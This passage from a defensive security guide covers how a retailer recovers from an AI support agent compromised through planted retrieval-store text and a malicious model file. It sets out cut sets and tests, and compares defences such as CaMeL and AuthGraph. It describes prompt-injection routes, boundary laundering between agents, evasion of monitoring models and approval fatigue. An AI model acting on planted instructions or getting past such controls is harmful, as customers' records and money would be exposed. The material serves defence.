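To prevent reinfection, staff should clean a part only after they have cleaned or switched off everything that can write to it. The wiki, the store and the support agent form a loop, so a cleaned part can pick up the planted text again from another part. Blocking the agent's edits in the first step breaks the loop. Staff can then replace the model file, rebuild the host, correct the wiki, clean the store and reconnect the agents, in that order.

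The rule can't cover everyone who writes to the store, because members of the public will keep submitting tickets. A rebuilt part can also still be open to the same misuse. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service and resumed evaluations on 7 July, agents soon built another message board there.

### Cleaning a store when some planted passages are unknown

The investigator has found three planted passages, but there may be others. Reading a random sample is a poor way to find them. If the store holds 20,000 passages and five undiscovered ones are malicious, a person who reads 300 at random has only a 7% chance of seeing any of the five (1 − 0.985⁵).

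Staff can instead remove passages by date, writer or source. In this illustrative comparison, 12,000 of the 20,000 passages come from tickets and 8,000 from the wiki, and the nightly job adds about 300. The compromised host started on Monday, and the last snapshot before that is from Sunday night.

| Method | What the retailer loses | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore Sunday's snapshot | About 1,200 passages from four nights, until staff check and reload them | Anything planted before the snapshot |
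| Remove by writer | Very little, since the host's credential had no legitimate reason to write to the store | Anything written under an identity that nobody suspects, or during a gap in the logs |
| Re-index from trusted sources | 12,000 ticket passages, until staff review them | Planted text or errors in the sources that staff trust |

The right snapshot depends on when the compromise began. An investigator who knew only about Thursday's passage might choose Wednesday's snapshot. If the attacker's program wrote one of the other passages on Tuesday, that snapshot would restore it. NIST therefore says to check backups for signs of compromise before using them. If the date is uncertain, going back another week would remove about 2,100 more passages, but staff could reload most of them from the original tickets.

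Removing passages based on who wrote them keeps the most data, but staff have to trace indirect writes too. The host's credential wrote three passages directly, but the altered wiki page entered the store through the nightly job, so a search for the credential's writes would miss it. Staff also have to find every page the support agent edited after reading a planted passage and remove the copies of those pages.

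Re-indexing removes any passage that has no source document, whoever wrote it. But the sources have to be trusted, because the nightly job would reload any malicious ticket that staff had not deleted. Reviewing 12,000 ticket passages at 200 a day would take one person 60 working days.

The retailer's store records verified writers, so removal by writer is a reasonable choice for the toaster incident. If the log had gaps after Sunday, staff could restore the snapshot and then remove anything in it from a suspect writer. The only planted text left would be what an unsuspected writer had added before Sunday. If the attacker had an administrator's login for the store, neither the log nor the snapshots would be reliable, and the retailer would do better to re-index the checked wiki pages and add tickets back as staff review them.

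### What current guidance asks for

Published guidance largely agrees that responders should contain the harm quickly, keep evidence and test the system before restoring it. In Microsoft's three-stage approach, responders block known harmful inputs and restrict access in the first hour, extend those measures to related variants within 24 hours, and fix the source over the following days or weeks. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) gives an example for critical incidents that allows 15 minutes for initial containment, four hours for eradication and eight hours for restoring service.

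The retailer could block the agent's tools within 15 minutes. A four-hour limit is much harder to meet when the cause may lie three layers away, and a team trying to meet it might be tempted to delete the planted passage and declare the incident over.

The guidance is less complete on retrieval stores. In the Coalition for Secure AI's two sample playbooks for poisoned stores, responders quarantine suspicious entries, review them, and clean or rebuild the index. Neither playbook has a step for revoking the access of whoever wrote the entries. OWASP describes the poisoning of retrieval stores, but its eradication list for attacks on AI systems includes cleaning training data and omits cleaning the store.

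There is even less advice on several layers failing together. The Coalition for Secure AI lists containment measures for each type of system, but for an agent that uses retrieval it recommends only combining strategies, with a focus on the security of interfaces. Responders following its prompt-injection playbook classify each attack by which of three routes it took, and take the agent offline only if the attack came through the agent's own configuration. If the instruction was in a retrieved document, they filter the document and alert the security team, which would leave the email tool running in the toaster incident.

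Another of its playbooks, for stolen cloud credentials, does isolate the machine and disable the keys. The retailer would need both this playbook and one for the store. The format allows one playbook to start another, but none of the six samples does this, so the retailer would have to work out the order itself.

For supply-chain attacks, OWASP advises responders to isolate the compromised model, then check whether the attacker moved into other systems while reviewing shared libraries, datasets and processing pipelines in parallel. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built its response method around how components interact and how someone could modify them. This suits a chain better than a method built around a list of separate attacks.

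Some of the general advice in NIST's guide applies well to a chain, although the guide isn't specific to AI. It tells responders to check other potential targets, as well as the known ones, for signs of compromise, and warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed. It also says to restore essential services in the appropriate order, which each organisation has to determine. The retailer can get that order from its blast-radius map. Microsoft's page still refers readers to the previous edition of the guide, which NIST replaced in April 2025.

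### Tests before service resumes

The retailer should run these tests on the rebuilt system before customers can use it. If one fails, the assistant stays offline.

1. Try every revoked credential from a separate machine. Every attempt must fail.
2. Compare the hash of the loaded model file with the checked copy, and search all other machines for the malicious file's hash. The first must match, and the search must find nothing outside the evidence archive.
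3. Repeat the searches from the 23 requests that received the planted passage. None may return that passage, the other two planted passages or the altered wiki page.
4. Put the planted passage into a test copy with invented customers and run the recorded input 100 times. The email system must refuse the outside address every time, whatever the model does. A temporary limit on recipients is enough to pass while the retailer decides on permanent controls.
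5. Restart the host and run the nightly job, then repeat the third test. Check that the host has started no unexpected programs and contacted no unapproved addresses.
6. Rerun a standard set of ordinary requests and known attacks. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend this because a change to a prompt, filter or model can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. A new filter might stop the attack and also block the shop's real warranty page.

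The fourth test checks the email system because 100 clean runs would prove little about the model. It would take about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

The problem can still return after the system passes these tests. Microsoft recommends a *watch period* after each stage of repair, with written criteria for ending it. In the toaster incident, the harmful email came three days after the host's restart, so one day without trouble would be weak evidence that the repair had worked. The retailer might watch for a week, and switch the tools off again if anyone tries a revoked credential or a planted passage reappears.

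The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends restoring service in phases, with leadership approval at key stages. The support agent could first answer questions from the checked wiki pages without using any tools. Staff could then restore order lookups, emails and refunds one at a time, so that if the problem returns, they know which change came just before it. They should restore the wiki-editing tool last, if at all, because it would reopen the loop.

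## Choosing which links to cut first

Before the support agent gets all its tools back, the retailer has to decide which permanent changes to make first. A *cut set* is a set of links whose removal closes every known route to a given outcome. It is *minimal* if keeping any one of those links would leave a route open.

### Cut sets for the support assistant

Suppose the retailer wants to prevent two outcomes: the agent emails customer records to a stranger, or it pays refunds that nobody is owed. Route A starts with a planted ticket. Route B starts with a malicious model file and reaches the agent's tools either through the retrieval store or, by the shortcut, through the inference server's answers. The retailer could cut five links:

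- *Tickets*: the nightly job copies only tickets that staff have checked.
- *Write access*: the host's credential can no longer write to the store.
- *Model file*: the host loads only files that the retailer has verified.
- *Email*: the email tool sends only to the customer on the open ticket, and the database returns only that customer's records.
- *Refunds*: the refund system pays only the buyer, and only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item.

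Five links give 32 combinations, few enough to check by hand. These results assume that each cut works perfectly.

| Links cut | Emailed records | Refunds nobody is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Closed | Open |
| Email and refunds | Closed | Closed |
| Tickets and write access | Open through the server's answers | Open through the server's answers |
| Tickets and model file | Closed | Closed |

Cutting tickets and write access closes both known entries to the store. On a graph without the shortcut, that pair would look like a cut set for both outcomes. With the shortcut included, the only two minimal cut sets are the exits (email and refunds) and the entries (tickets and the model file).

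### Why the exits come before the entries

Suppose an attacker steals an employee's login and plants an instruction in the wiki. Neither route A nor route B includes this entry point, so cutting tickets and the model file wouldn't stop the attack. The email and refund rules would still work, because an attacker has to use those tools however the instruction got in. The retailer can list the agent's four tools, but not everyone who might one day get text into the store.

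Entry controls also tend to miss some attacks. If staff miss one planted ticket in ten, an attacker who submits ten tickets has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the checks are independent.

Exit controls also have gaps, because a cut set covers only the outcomes that someone wrote down. An attacker on the inference host can read customer records in the prompts and send them out over the host's network connection, without using the email tool. The support agent can also edit a wiki page that the finance agent reads. The retailer therefore has four exits to control: email, refunds, wiki edits and the host's outgoing connections.

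These controls make the assistant less useful. Under the email rule, the agent can't forward a photo of a crushed parcel to the courier. Under the refund rule, the customer with the cracked kettle has to send it back and wait. The retailer could have staff approve refunds instead, but 100 refunds a day at two minutes each would take over three hours. The retailer can measure the loss by running ordinary tasks with and without each restriction, much as PRISM's developers did.

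Screening tickets isn't cheap either, because the new ones could take one person most of each working day.

### What each control cuts

| Control | Link it cuts | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified model files | From a malicious file to the host | Flaws in the server software | Slower model updates |
| Isolated inference host | From the host to other machines | Altered answers from the server | Network rules to maintain |
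| Restricted writers to the store | From tickets or the host to the store | Bad text from a permitted writer | Review time and older answers |
| Separation of untrusted text from authority to act | From planted text to tool calls | False facts, and a compromised server | Some tasks fail |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | From a stolen key to other systems | Misuse while the key works | More keys to issue and track |
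| Approval for irreversible actions | From a tool call to lasting harm | Mistakes by the approver | Staff time |
| Limits on outbound traffic | From a compromised machine to the attacker | Data sent through permitted services | Some legitimate connections fail |

NVIDIA recommends blocking all outbound connections by default and allowing only those the agent's tasks need. The retailer's inference host responds to the agent and occasionally fetches a model file, so its allowlist would be short. NVIDIA also recommends giving an agent a narrowly scoped token for each task and revoking the token when the task ends.

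### Designs that enforce limits outside the model

Separating untrusted text from authority is the hardest of these controls to build, because the agent has to read tickets to do its job. Researchers have tried several designs in which ordinary code rather than the model controls whether a tool call runs.

One approach is *mandatory access control*, in which an administrator sets rules that the programs they govern can't change. Ji, Wu and colleagues apply it to agents with a system called SEAgent in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). They give every tool, agent and database a label, such as "trusted" or "unverified". While the agent works, SEAgent records how information passes between them and blocks any call that would complete a forbidden path.

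On the AgentDojo benchmark, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39% to zero. On another benchmark, attacks through poisoned retrieved text succeeded 50% to 80% of the time without SEAgent and never with it. The effect on ordinary work is less clear, because Ji and colleagues measured it on different benchmarks. The share of correct tool calls rose from 70% to 75% in tasks that needed one tool, but fell from 79% to 71% in tasks that needed two. They also report good results for teams of agents, but they switched the security rules off for that test.

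The retailer couldn't use SEAgent's rule for retrieved text unchanged. The rule blocks all but the least sensitive tools once the agent has read from an unverified database. The retailer's program searches a database full of public tickets before every answer, so the rule would probably block every email and refund. The retailer could avoid this by keeping tickets in a separate database and letting the agent act only on checked wiki pages.

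AuthGraph, the defence from Wang and colleagues, uses a plan to check where the values in a tool call came from. A separate model writes the plan from only the user's request and the list of tools. At the retailer, the plan might require the refund amount to come from the order record. AuthGraph can't detect a false value that comes from the right source, such as a refund amount from an order record that someone has altered.

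CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. It never sees what the tools return.
2. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it.
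3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the operator's policies.

In the kettle incident, the privileged model would have planned a search, a summary and a reply. The ticket's last line could have corrupted the summary, but it couldn't have added a database query to the program.

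The policies in step 4 are necessary because planted text can still change a value. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent whose owner asked it to let her daughter in with an ID from a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but planted text replaced the ID, so the agent gave an intruder access.

A second weakness appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL. One agent read job applicants' details from a database that also contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put a summary of the results into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through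 separate channels.

| Design and tester | Benchmark | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent, Ji and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39% to 0% | Not reported on this benchmark |
| AuthGraph, Wang and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% to 1% | 79% to 76% |
| CaMeL, Wang and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% to 0% | 79% to 53% |
| AuthGraph, Wang and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% to 2% | 53% to 51% |
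| CaMeL, Wang and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% to 0% | 53% to 0% |
| CaMeL in each agent, Peters-Gill and colleagues | MultiAgentDojo, five models | 12.9% to 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on AssetOpsBench |
| Multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues | MultiAgentDojo, five models | 12.9% to 0.0% | 24.8 points lower on AssetOpsBench |

CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks, which are more open-ended than AgentDojo's. Wang and colleagues ran that test, and their own design competes with CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a large drop in task completion. Most of the failures they saw were on tasks where the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. The drop may shrink as models improve. With the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task completion by 13.4 points.

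The designs that scored zero in the table may still be breakable. Each model in the MultiAgentDojo test faced 949 attacks, so zero successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The attacks were also fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that as immunity. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's information tracking has not been proved sound, and gives examples where information leaks past it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits one such gap, in which a value keeps its "trusted" label even though untrusted text determined it.

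Another limitation of CaMeL is that it checks each call only when the program reaches it. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program against the rules before any tool runs. If a rule requires staff to approve every wiki edit, a plan without an approval step fails the check before the agent sends any email. The model then receives the failing path and can repair its plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

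CaMeL and AuthGraph were designed for trustworthy users, such as an employee or a homeowner giving orders to an assistant. The retailer's support agent takes requests from the public, so an attacker can write in as a customer and ask for someone else's records. CaMeL would treat that as a legitimate request. Neither design would stop an attacker on the inference host, who could alter the plan itself. The retailer needs its limits on email, records and refunds whichever design it chooses.

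### What the theory of least autonomy proves

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to decide which agents should be able to influence each other. *Least autonomy* extends least privilege by also counting what an agent could cause through other agents.

The theory arranges a company's resources in a tree and measures how far apart two actions are:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

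*D* is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. *F* is a sensitivity multiplier from 1 to 2. Suppose each of the retailer's departments is a branch at depth 1, and *F* is 1.75. Reading a customer record and issuing a refund, both in customer service, are 0.22 apart. Issuing a refund and reading the payroll are 0.875 apart.

One agent influences another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their actions are at least a chosen distance apart. A system satisfies least autonomy under three conditions:

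- No agent's actions span more than a set distance, counting the actions of every agent it can influence.
- Someone has authorised each influence between agents.
- No group of agents can combine to defeat an approval or a required separation.

Parisel proves that the distance between two actions is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third action. Parisel also proves that if the test finds a dangerous combination of agents, adding more agents or lowering the threshold for influence never hides it.

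The distance result limits the theory's usefulness, because if two agents meet at a shared resource, such as a wiki page, their combined span can't exceed the larger of their separate spans. Agents connected only in this way can break the distance limit only if one of them already breaks it alone. The HR agent, for instance, reads both a customer-service wiki and the payroll, so an ordinary review of that agent would find the same breach. The requirement to authorise each influence would help the retailer more, because someone would have to approve or remove the link from the support agent to the HR agent.

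Neither result shows that a passing system is safe. The theory assumes that people have labelled every resource, approval and separation correctly, and it ignores time and the order of events. It treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart. Parisel works through an example with an invented company and reports no test on a real one.

### Layers that fail together

Security teams that are unsure about any single control often add another, an approach called *defence in depth*. The ablation test for AuthGraph supports this approach. The full design let 1% of attacks through, but removing any one of its three checks raised that to between 12% and 21%. The checks tested different things: whether the plan had already ended, whether the tool fitted the task, and whether each value came from the right source.

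Layers help much less if they depend on the same thing, as the common-cause calculation for the filter and the email check showed. The judge models that NVIDIA's testers got past share the weakness of the models they judge. The retailer could make this mistake with any of three shared parts:

- *Identity*: the approval page accepts the support agent's service account, so the agent can approve its own refunds.
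- *Model*: the passage filter and the email check both use the inference server.
- *Log*: the refund alert and the wiki alert both read the agent's log, so neither goes off if that log stops.

A reviewer can use the method used for attack routes to find which failures would disable every safeguard on a route. If one failure is enough, the safeguards count as a single layer, however many there are.

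### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests when they see too many, so human approval can fail even though a person doesn't share the model's weaknesses. In a study of 16 users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had gone through on automatic approval. Some users had turned that on because they faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

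People also approve harmful actions that they do see. In a randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% to 67% of prompts for actions that went beyond the task, depending on the permission system. If decisions are independent, an attacker who makes five attempts at the 40% rate has a 92% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.6⁵). In the study's initial sample, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than a group with a human in the loop.

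A careful approver can still miss an attack that spans several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time can't reveal when one of them completes a forbidden sequence. For example, fifty $200 refunds may each look reasonable when a different member of staff reviews each one.

Asking less often may therefore make approval more effective. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut approval prompts in its coding tool by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox's limits are correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation when it can't. The retailer could let the agent reply to customers freely and require approval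 only for refunds without a returned item. It shouldn't assume that approval cuts the link, so the refund system should still enforce the daily cap.

### An order for the retailer

The retailer can start with changes that cost almost nothing, then control the exits, and then reduce the number of attacks that get in.

1. Remove the host's permission to write to the store. This is no cut set by itself, but no legitimate task uses the permission.
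2. Limit email and database queries to the customer on the open ticket. This closes the leak of records by email, even from entries that nobody has listed.
3. Set the refund cap at once, because the warehouse rule will take longer to build.
4. Block the host's outgoing connections, except to approved addresses.
5. Replace the wiki-editing tool with one that sends suggestions to staff.
6. Verify each new model file and screen tickets. These checks come after the exits because they miss some attacks, but they still reduce the number that the other controls have to stop.
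7. Try a design such as AuthGraph or CaMeL on a copy of the system. Measure how many ordinary requests it completes, since a design that fails a quarter of them may cost more than the attacks it would prevent.

A newly discovered attack can change this order. If the investigator finds that a program on the host is already sending prompts to an outside address, step 4 comes first.
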